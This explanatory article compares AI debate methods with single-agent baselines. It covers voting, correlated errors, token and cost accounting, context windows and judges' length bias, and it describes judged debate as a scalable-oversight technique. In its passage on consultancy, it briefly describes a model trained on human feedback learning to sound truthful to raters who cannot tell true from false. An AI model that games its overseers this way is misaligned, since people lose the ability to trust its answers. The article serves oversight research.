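# Comparing AI debate with single-agent answers at equal length and cost

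## What is being compared when debate is set against a single AI answer?

AI debate is a family of methods in which two or more AI systems, nearly always large language models, exchange written arguments to help answer a question. Some researchers use debate to get better answers from the models themselves. For example, several copies of a model solve a maths problem, read one another's solutions and revise their own. Others use it to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Two models defend opposite answers, and a judge who could not settle the question alone picks a winner. Researchers usually test both kinds of debate against one model working alone, and debate tends to use more model calls, more text, or both.

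### Tokens, calls and the context window

Language models read and write in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, per token. A call is one request to a model, and the provider charges for both the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes, often at different rates. Many current models also write intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI bills this hidden text as output, so a user can be charged for many more tokens than appear in the reply. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use "thinking tokens" to mean all the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

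All the tokens of one call, thinking included, have to fit into the model's context window, the most it can read and write at once. Anthropic's current models have windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, according to Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows*. The window matters to debate because an agent has to read the other agents' messages in the same space where it does its own reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, write the room left for reasoning as

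*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

where *W* is the window, *q* the length of the question, *n* the number of agents, *m* the average length of a message and *c* a small fixed overhead. Take a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and messages of 400, and ignore the overhead. An agent working alone has 1,800 tokens to think with. In a group of three it has 1,000, and in a group of five only 200. Nobody fills a million-token window with two short messages, of course, so the squeeze is serious only where an experimenter or a budget caps the window far below what the model allows. Nguyen and colleagues found that debate's handicap nearly disappeared once the window was loose.

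### Agents that pool and revise their answers

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that later work on multi-agent debate usually starts from. Each agent, typically a copy of the same model, first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated response. Every agent writes once per round, and the experimenter chooses the number of rounds. By the end the agents nearly always agree, and if they don't, a majority vote can decide the answer.

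In the paper's example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents calculate the total number of gems. One makes an algebra mistake and answers 225, while the other correctly answers 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the correct solution, the first agent changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong, and then accepts 595 a round later.

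The purpose of debate here is to get a better answer from the same model, with no human involved. Du and colleagues reported cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one. A vote over wrong answers returns a wrong answer, so these cases are a good reason to suspect that the exchange does something a vote cannot. They don't prove it, because an agent that tried the problem again without reading the others' attempts might also have got it right.

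### Two AIs before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

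"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a fact they had not thought of, and the debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

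The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, an agent trained to win debates should end up telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They also expected debates to be short. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and if two strong opponents chose the path, it is evidence about the rest. The method was therefore not meant to get its power from length. After training, a developer can also use the agents' opening answers without running the debate.

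Experiments with language models have mostly skipped the training and measured only how well the judge does. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a short story. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose to include, which a tool checks against the text. This gap in information imitates a supervisor who knows less than the system they supervise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar experiment with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team.

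Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explicitly distinguish two uses of debate. They ask whether a judge weaker than the debaters reaches the right answer, and do not study debate as a way for models to improve their own answers.

### What the single agent does

A condition in an experiment is an arm, and the arm that goes by the name "single agent" can be any of several things.

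The least expensive baseline for multi-agent debate is a single call that returns one answer, often with an instruction to reason step by step. A stronger baseline gives the single agent a large thinking budget. Tran and Kiela fix a total number of thinking tokens, let the single agent use all of them on one chain of reasoning in one call, and divide the same total among the debating agents. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced another baseline, self-consistency, which samples the same model several times on the same prompt, with enough randomness for the reasoning to vary, and takes the most common answer. Each sample is generated without seeing the others.

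*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) bases its definition on that last feature. A thread is a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the question and the thread's own earlier output. One long thread is "more thinking", and many one-call threads with a vote at the end are "more samples". A system counts as "more agents" if any call reads the output of another thread. This definition is slightly odd, since a model that reads nine independent samples and writes a synthesis counts as multi-agent, though few people would call that a debate. But it does isolate what debate is supposed to add, which is that calls can read the output of other threads.

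Judged debate needs other comparisons because it tests whether a judge decides better. The standard one is consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and the judge may ask questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Kenton and colleagues suspect that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant's answer is chosen at random.

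The judge can also answer alone. Story-based tasks use two versions of this baseline, which Khan and colleagues call the naive and the expert judge. The naive judge sees only the question and the two options, which gives a lower reference point based on guesswork and background knowledge. The expert judge has the full story, which shows roughly the best result any debate could achieve.

When copies of a model debate to solve a problem, the single agent they are compared with is a solver trying to be right, whereas in judged debate it is often an advocate assigned an answer that is wrong half the time. A finding that debate beats a single agent in front of a judge is therefore very little evidence about whether three copies of a model should argue over a maths problem.

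### Nine calls against one

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, counting their independent opening answers as the first round, and score higher than a single agent that answers once. The debate uses nine calls, three per agent, and the single agent uses one.

Perhaps the agents caught one another's mistakes. Perhaps nine attempts at a problem simply have a better chance of landing on the right answer than one attempt does. Or the extra calls gave the model more reasoning to build on, and it would have done as well thinking alone for the same length of time. The experiment cannot say, because it changed all of these at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the problem as an identity:

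debate − single answer = (debate − best method without communication on the same resources) + (that method − single answer)

Only the first bracket is due to the exchange between agents. A two-arm experiment measures the sum, which can be well above zero even when the first bracket is zero or negative.

The figure of nine calls comes from published experiments. To limit the expense, Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds of debate. That means six calls if the opening answers count as a round, as they do in Du and colleagues' own illustration, and nine if they don't. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the method with the same prompts and counted nine responses, made up of three opening answers and then two rounds of exchange. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths word problems, the debate got 83.0%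 right and a single response 76.7%, but a vote over nine independent samples did better than either. Du and colleagues had also included a majority vote among their baselines, but by Huang and colleagues' count it was over three responses.

Counting model calls understates how many more tokens debate uses than a single agent, because from the second round on every agent also reads what the others wrote. In one measurement from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), with a small reasoning model on the maths benchmark GSM-Hard, debate used 22,346 tokens per question, more than twelve times the single agent's 1,811.

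### Computation, length and information

Calls and tokens measure computation, the work done to produce an answer, including work that no one sees. A judged debate may also have a longer record, the transcript the judge reads before deciding, and that record may contain more information, meaning relevant facts the judge did not already have. Computation, record length and information often increase together, but an experimenter can raise any one of them while holding another fixed.

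In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a debate can use far more computation than its length suggests. The debaters reason on a private scratchpad that the judge never sees. They also use best-of-16 sampling, in which a model drafts an argument sixteen times and a selecting model keeps the most persuasive draft. If both debaters choose every argument this way over three rounds, they write 96 drafts and the judge reads six. The transcript is still limited to 900 words. Each debater gets 150 words per argument and a consultant gets 300, so that debates and consultancies are the same length. The limit is partly meant to counter verbosity bias, the tendency of judges, especially AI judges, to prefer longer arguments regardless of quality.

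A debate does not always have the longer record. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's limit, so a round had the same maximum length in both arms, but they let the judge decide when to stop. The consultancies ran longer, and the debates were 68% as long.

Information is the hardest of the three to measure. The stories in that experiment averaged 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 of them per round, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story. Michael and colleagues point out that an endless debate could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as the debaters. To discourage this, they deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each additional round. Each round adds length and usually information, but restating a claim adds only length, while one well-chosen quotation can decide the question. Two 900-word transcripts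 can also give the judge quite different information if a consultant chose all the quotations in one and two opponents chose those in the other. People disagree about whether that difference is an unfair advantage or the whole point of debate.

In multi-agent debate on a maths problem, every agent starts from the same prompt and none has a private source to quote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that under this condition, and without outside tools, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. Scores can still go up, since a model of limited ability often does better when it works over the same material for longer. Debate is one way to do this extra work, as are sampling again and thinking longer.

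## How can more text alone make debate look better?

Extra attempts and extra reasoning can each raise a debate's score even if the agents never make a useful point to one another. Longer arguments can do the same when a judge decides the outcome. Measurements on a single agent predict part of the gain, so a reader can often estimate how large a lead to expect from the extra text alone.

### Voting over repeated attempts

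Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, and an experimenter asks it three times and takes the majority answer. All three answers are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With nine answers, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.73, even though no copy of the model reads another's answer.

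The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). If each voter is right more often than not and the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake tells you nothing about whether another is mistaken, a larger jury is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower its score to 35% and nine votes lower it to 27%, because the majority then tends to favor the wrong answer.

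On questions with many possible answers, a model that is wrong more often than right can still gain from voting, because its wrong answers are split among different options. Nguyen and colleagues give the exact condition. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common mistake, voting favours the correct answer whenever the model's accuracy is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With two options there is only one possible mistake, so *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. With ten options and evenly spread mistakes, *c* is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. A model that solves a maths problem in 30% of its attempts can gain from voting as long as the most common mistake makes up less than about 43% of its wrong answers.

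A debate that ends in a majority vote gets this gain automatically, and so does one in which the agents drift towards the most common opening answer.

### Copies that fail together

The figure of 0.73 assumes independent errors, but errors by copies of one model are far from independent. Even though each copy answers without seeing the others, they all tend to find the same questions easy or hard. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, nine votes leave its accuracy at 0.6, because all nine copies give the same verdict on every question.

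Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The usual measure is the correlation *r* between two votes, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two copies are always right or wrong together. With *n* votes that are each right with probability *p*, the share of right votes has variance

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Independent votes would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correlated group is therefore only as steady as a smaller group of independent voters, and the size of that smaller group is

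effective votes = *n* / (1 + *r*(*n* − 1))

Nguyen and colleagues measured *r* for copies of five open models on four benchmarks, before any copy had read another's answer. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.80 and hardly changed with the size of the group. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, *r* was about 0.35 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, so nine votes are worth 9/(1 + 0.35 × 8), or about 2.4 independent ones. For Google's Gemma-3-12B on the harder competition problems of MATH500, *r* was about 0.78, so nine votes are worth about 1.2. However many copies vote, their votes can't be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, which is 2.9 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

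For the model that is right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.35 between errors lowers the accuracy of a nine-vote majority from 0.73 to roughly 0.62. This figure uses a normal approximation, and the exact value depends on how the errors cluster, which a single correlation can't capture. Extra attempts still help, but a textbook calculation can overstate the gain several times over.

Using different models instead of copies does not remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and counted the majority label from 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% right, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation where the same nine models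 voted independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent voters. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall.

The task there was labelling, without debate, but panels of AI judges have the same limit. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, which cost a third as much.

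### More room to reason

Even one answer improves if the model has more room to work it out. Nguyen and colleagues capped a single agent's output at seven levels, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and fitted a curve to its scores:

accuracy = *p* × *g*ᵏ / (*g*ᵏ + *h*ᵏ)

Here *g* is the token cap, *p* is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited room, *h* is the cap at which it reaches half of *p*, and *k* sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the fitted values were *p* = 87.4%, *h* = 256 tokens and *k* = 6.9. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy below 1% at 128 tokens, 43.7% at 256, 86.7% at 512 and 87.4% at 1,024.

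The score climbs so steeply because a model that runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer usually gets no credit. The median solution was 264 tokens long, so a 256-token limit would cut off at least half of the solutions. Raising the limit from 256 tokens to 512 doubles the score, but raising it from 512 to 1,024 adds less than one point. Debate, or any other method that uses more tokens, can therefore gain a lot over a single agent limited to 256 tokens but almost nothing over one limited to 1,024.

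Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate work before answering, show the same shape at larger budgets. Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that require several linked facts. Tran and Kiela reported these averages for the single agent across the four models and two benchmarks:

| Thinking-token budget | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
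|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% |

Raising the thinking budget from 100 to 500 tokens adds ten points, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds less than one. Scores level off partly because the models stop using the extra tokens. With 1,000 thinking tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 on average on one of the two benchmarks. So even if a larger budget doesn't raise an agent's score, the agent might have done better had it thought for longer.

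These models are from 2025, and the point where the curve flattens depends on the model and the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found the halfway point at 433 tokens on MATH500, compared with 256 on GSM8K, so a threshold from one experiment can't be applied to another. The lead that extra reasoning can produce depends on where the single agent was on its own curve, which researchers have to measure.

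Anthropic, which sells multi-agent products, made the best-known statement of this effect in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In that system, a lead agent splits a research question into parts and sends other agents to search for each part. The system beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The engineers concluded that using several agents pays off chiefly because it lets the system put enough tokens into a task.

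In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat. A multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also reported that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

This is weaker evidence about debate than it may seem. The agents in Anthropic's system divide up the work instead of arguing. They also read different web pages, so their extra tokens bring in facts that a debate over a maths problem couldn't find. And the 80% is a correlation across runs, which doesn't show what would happen if a particular run were forced to use more tokens. The post does show that a 90% lead can occur alongside a roughly fourfold difference in token use, and that the people who built the system credit the extra tokens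 for the lead.

### Longer arguments in front of a judge

The length of a response can affect its grade when a human or AI judge reads it, but not when a program checks the final maths answer against an answer key.

One way Khan and colleagues tried to improve their debaters was to have a model criticise a draft argument and then revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the judge was responding to better arguments or just to more words.

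Khan and colleagues found that debaters' ratings rose with the number of words they were told to write. In their tournament, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated 291 questions about short stories under instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, which made six players. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Each player met only some of the others, as in a Swiss tournament, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess uses. A player rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their matches.

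Khan and colleagues read this as a preference for long arguments over shorter, more truthful ones, and they list favouring longer arguments, even lower-quality ones, among their judge biases. The tournament alone doesn't quite show that. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations and rebuttals than a 100-word one, and a judge who has never seen the story has good reason to find the extra material convincing. The result is also from 2024, on models that their developers have long since replaced. Still, the problem was one reason Khan and colleagues set a 900-word limit. Such limits need some enforcement, since Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for.

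*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) later used padding to separate length from content. It tested judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with 50 pairs it is hard to tell scores that small from zero.

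Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one and so lacked some of its content. All five judges preferred the complete answer, in 88% to 100% of pairs. So even the judges that rewarded padding could detect missing content, and a judge that penalises padding isn't simply penalising length.

Models that judge images along with text have a similar weakness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that making an equivalent answer wordier swayed these judges more easily than changing the order of the answers. Some AI judges prefer longer arguments strongly and others hardly at all, so researchers running a debate study have to check their own judge.

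There is less evidence on human judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, cite a 2023 experiment by Saito and colleagues in which AI judges preferred longer answers more than humans did. Soumik found something comparable for formatting. Two people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. On this evidence, surface features sway human judges less than most AI judges, but they may still sway humans.

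When an experimenter asks a judge to choose between a debate's final answer and a single agent's, the debate's answer may win because the judge prefers longer answers, if it is the longer one. Within a debate, that preference favors neither debater if both write the same number of words.

More text can also widen debate's lead over consultancy by making the judge less accurate with a consultant. The consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. If longer arguments make the consultant more convincing whether or not it is right, they move the judge's accuracy towards 50%. In a debate, the other side's equally long argument counteracts this effect. Khan and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell when they made consultants more persuasive by other means.

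### Finding the cause of a lead

An experimenter can separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of debate by taking a majority vote over the agents' opening answers, before any agent has read another's, and comparing it with the debate's final answer. Any lead this vote has over a single answer comes from voting. That lead should be concentrated on questions that the model gets right on some tries and wrong on others, and it should level off as the group grows, at the point the correlation predicts.

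To test whether a debate's lead comes from extra reasoning, the experimenter can run the single agent at a range of token allowances, plot its accuracy, and place the debate on the same plot at the total number of tokens it used. In Tran and Kiela's averages, a single agent scores 39.0% with 500 thinking tokens and 41.8% with 1,000. A hypothetical debate that scored 41% using 1,000 thinking tokens would beat the single agent with 500 tokens but lose to the one with 1,000. A lead that comes from extra reasoning shrinks as the single agent gets more tokens. If the debate is still ahead once more tokens no longer improve the single agent's accuracy, the lead could come from voting or from the argument, so the experimenter also needs the comparison with a vote.

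A judge's preference for longer answers follows the word count and changes from judge to judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) offers a simple check, which takes the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy when the shorter answer is right. If a judge gets 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the difference is 20 points in favour of length. The check needs only transcripts that the experimenter already has. However, an answer may be longer because its author had more evidence, in which case a good judge would show a gap too.

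Padding an answer and asking the judge again gets around this. AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that flip on a repeat from the share that flip after padding. For example, a judge that changes 12% of its verdicts after padding and 3% on a repeat has an excess of 9 points. They pad the worse answer in one test to catch judges that reward length, and the better answer in another to catch judges that punish it. If a judge punishes length, a longer debate would look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the problem Khan and colleagues had.

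## Which quantities should be counted, and how are they measured?

An experimenter who plots a debate and a single agent on the same chart has to choose whether to measure usage in model calls, money or total tokens. A debate with three agents and three rounds uses as many model calls as nine independent samples. In the example worked out below, it costs as much as about twelve samples and uses as many total tokens as almost twenty-two. A debate that beats nine samples may not beat twenty-two, so the choice of unit can change which method performs better.

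### Calls and output tokens

Model calls are the easiest quantity to count. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, note that the number of calls can be calculated before an experiment, but consider it only a rough guide to cost. They compared debate with self-consistency on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, allowing each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Six agents debating for three rounds make 18 calls, slightly fewer than self-consistency makes to draw 20 samples. But self-consistency's advantage was much larger when they counted tokens, including those the agents read, than when they counted calls.

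Counting calls also gives a one-word verdict the same weight as a ten-page proof. Experimenters using commercial agent services may not know the true number of calls, because one request can trigger several hidden model calls. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "call inflation" for the risk that a provider pads this number.

Output tokens are a better measure because they count how much the models write, but they leave out what the models read. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three-round debates between three agents with nine independent samples, using 23 small open-weight models on five tasks. On average, the debates produced 1.06 times as many output tokens as the samples, but used 3.42 times as many tokens when input was included.

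### What a debate costs

Suppose *n* agents debate for *R* rounds, counting the independent opening answers as the first round. The question is *q* tokens long and every message is *m* tokens long. Each agent writes one message per round, so

output = *nRm*

Each of the *nR* calls includes the question, which adds up to *nRq* input tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads all *n* messages from the round before, including its own. That is *nm* tokens for each of *n* agents in each of *R* − 1 rounds, so

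input = *nRq* + *n*(*R* − 1)*nm*

The amount of text agents read from one another grows with the square of the number of agents. Going from three agents to six doubles the amount they write and quadruples the amount they read from one another.

The table below compares a debate between three agents over three rounds with nine independent samples, assuming a 200-token question and 500-token messages. The cost row is in units of the price of one input token and assumes that an output token costs five times as much.

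| | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 |
| Output tokens | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Input tokens | 10,800 | 1,800 |
| All tokens | 15,300 | 6,300 |
| Cost | 33,300 | 24,300 |

The debate costs 1.37 times as much as the nine samples. One sample costs 200 + 5 × 500 = 2,700, so the debate costs as much as about twelve samples. If the experimenter matches total tokens instead, each sample uses 700 tokens and the debate uses as many as almost twenty-two samples.

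Matching the two methods on total tokens gives the single agent more samples, because this measure counts a token read the same as a token written. Wang and colleagues preferred it in 2024, when, by their account, many providers charged the same price for both. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, total tokens overstate the cost of the debate's reading.

Small accounting choices also change how many samples match a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of samples that use as many tokens as a debate, but it counts only the messages an agent reads from other agents, not its own messages that it rereads. For this example, the formula gives between 17 and 18 samples instead of 22. Wang and colleagues point out that when an experimenter requests several samples from one prompt in parallel, the provider counts the prompt only once. Nine samples then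 cost 22,700, and about thirteen cost as much as the debate.

### Full transcripts and cached prompts

Some debates keep every earlier round in the prompt instead of only the last one. An agent in round three then reads six messages instead of three. The total rereading becomes

*n*²*m* × *R*(*R* − 1)/2

which grows with the square of the number of rounds as well as the number of agents. In the example, input rises from 10,800 tokens to 15,300, and the debate costs as much as fourteen samples. With five rounds the two designs are much further apart, at 21,000 input tokens for the last-round version and 48,000 for the full transcript.

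This helps explain the figure of 3.42 from Ferreira and colleagues. If the question is very short compared with the messages and both arms write the same amount, three agents over three rounds use at most three times as many total tokens as nine samples when they reread only the last round, and at most four times as many when they reread everything. A ratio above three suggests that the agents were rereading old rounds, and Ferreira and colleagues describe a transcript that grows every round.

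Prompt caching can remove most of the extra cost of a full transcript. A provider that has just processed a prompt can store the result and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Suppose that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and that each agent's prompt begins with everything in its previous prompt. Over the full-transcript debate, each agent reads 3,200 new tokens and 1,900 cached ones. Input for all three agents then costs as much as 10,170 uncached tokens, slightly less than input for the last-round debate costs without caching.

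Caching discounts only text that matches an earlier prompt from the beginning, so an agent that drops old rounds loses most of the discount. The discount and its conditions depend on the provider. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends logging cached and uncached tokens separately, since a bill or log that leaves out cached text makes a long debate look shorter than it was.

Dollar cost is the only one of these measures that can combine the work of different models, such as an expensive debater and an inexpensive judge. But providers can change their prices without changing the computation, and a laboratory running an open model on its own machines pays no price per token. Readers can't check a dollar figure a year later unless the paper also gives the token counts and prices.

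### Elapsed time and the context window

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes the total duration of all calls from the time the user waits. If every call takes ten seconds, the debate and the nine samples each take 90 seconds in total. With enough machines to run calls side by side, the samples finish in ten seconds, but the debate takes thirty because no agent can start a round until the others have finished the previous one.

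Running time depends on the hardware. On a workstation with two graphics cards, Ferreira and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes for a batch of debates and 12 minutes for the matching samples. The ratio of debate time to sampling time averaged 1.61 across the five tasks, ranging from 1.32 on grade-school maths to 1.95 on writing biographies. Time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but laboratories with different machines can't compare their figures.

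The context window limits each call separately, so the relevant number is the size of the largest call. In the example, an agent in the last round reads 1,700 tokens and writes 500, a total of 2,200, compared with 700 for an independent sample. If the agent reads the full transcript, the total is 3,700. Reasoning models need far more, since they can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn.

Ferreira and colleagues found that small context windows had distorted their own results. Five of their models ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the debate transcripts filled them. The agents had no room left to write, so they returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In the worst case, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 24% with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one. Across all the paired comparisons,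 debate was 1.84 points behind sampling before Ferreira and colleagues fixed the windows and 0.06 points behind afterwards. Counting empty answers revealed the problem, which token totals alone would not have shown.

### A cap is not a measurement

Many experiments match thinking tokens by giving both arms the same cap. Tran and Kiela did this, and they acknowledge that they set only an upper limit and did not make the models use it. For Qwen3-30B, an open model, on FRAMES, one of their two benchmarks, the average numbers of thinking tokens per question were:

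| Cap | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 100 | 474 | 800 | 1,103 | 1,260 | 1,307 |
| Debate | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,944 | 3,414 | 4,061 |

The debate and the single agent use nearly the same number of tokens when the cap is 100 or 500, but at a cap of 10,000 the debate uses about three times as many. The single agent stops when it has an answer, after about 1,300 tokens on average. The debate divides its budget among several calls, each of which stops when it has its own answer, so its total keeps rising with the cap after the single agent's has levelled off.

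Debate used 2,700 more tokens than the single agent on this benchmark and still scored no higher, so the mismatch does not weaken Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If debate had scored higher, the extra tokens could have been the reason.

A token cap can also hold back the single agent. Ferreira and colleagues' software identified reasoning models by name and gave them 40,960 thinking tokens, but it missed eight of them, which got 4,096. On the hardest GPQA questions, the independent samples often ran out partway through their reasoning. Debaters had the same cap, but in later rounds they could start from the other agents' answers and finish sooner. Debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points, but it trailed by 0.6 after Ferreira and colleagues reran the eight models with the full budget. Neither difference was statistically significant. With the correct cap, the debates used only about 0.6 times as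 many tokens as the nine samples, even though both methods made nine calls under the same limit.

A count of thinking tokens also leaves out everything the agents read. That matters little in Tran and Kiela's debate, where the debaters reason privately and share only their answers, but it would matter much more in Du and colleagues' procedure, where agents read one another's full solutions.

### Counting Gemini's thoughts

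An experimenter can count every token with an open model, but with a commercial model has to rely on the provider's count or on whatever reasoning the provider chooses to show. Tran and Kiela recorded both measures for Google's Gemini 2.5 models and found that they differed.

Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit, so the model may go over or under it. Google's interface reports how many thinking tokens the model used and returns some text described as the model's thoughts. The table shows both measures for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the other benchmark. The sequential system is Tran and Kiela's main multi-agent design, in which one agent plans the steps, others carry them out in order, and a last one gives the answer.

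| | Single agent | Sequential system | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000: tokens reported | 637 | 599 | 833 |
| Cap of 1,000: visible words | 248 | 505 | 654 |
| Cap of 10,000: tokens reported | 1,687 | 1,681 | 4,390 |
| Cap of 10,000: visible words | 251 | 684 | 1,180 |

The single agent and the sequential system did about the same amount of thinking by Google's count, but the sequential system did two to three times as much when measured by the visible text.

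The choice between these measures changes how to read one of the paper's own results. In an error analysis with a cap of 1,000, Tran and Kiela grouped the questions by which system had answered correctly. They reported average thinking-token counts of 217 to 286 for the single agent and 483 to 565 for the sequential system. These figures probably measure visible text, because they are close to the visible word counts of 248 and 505 and far from the reported token counts of 637 and 599. If so, the single agent may have done more than twice as much thinking as the figures indicate. Read as token counts, they would mean that it left most of its budget unused and did half as much thinking as the sequential system.

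Visible thoughts are a poor measure of length because they are usually not the full reasoning. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI, Gemini and Claude show users only a summary, which does not have to get longer when the reasoning does. The single agent's visible text stayed at about 250 words while its reported tokens rose from 637 to 1,687. A system that makes several calls also returns several thought texts, so its total would be longer even if it reasoned no more.

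Tran and Kiela suggest that Google's count may include reasoning that never appears in the text. That fits the results at high caps but not at the lowest cap, 100, where the sequential system's reported count was 84 thinking tokens but it returned 469 visible words, or roughly 670 tokens. The visible text can't be just part of the counted reasoning if it is about eight times as long. Both results could be explained if the visible text were a separately written summary, but Google has not confirmed that this happens in these experiments.

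Visible text is still useful for studying errors. In 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequential system got right, the single agent's visible thoughts contained the correct answer, but its final answer was wrong. It is harder to conclude that an agent never considered an answer, since an answer missing from a summary may have appeared in the full reasoning.

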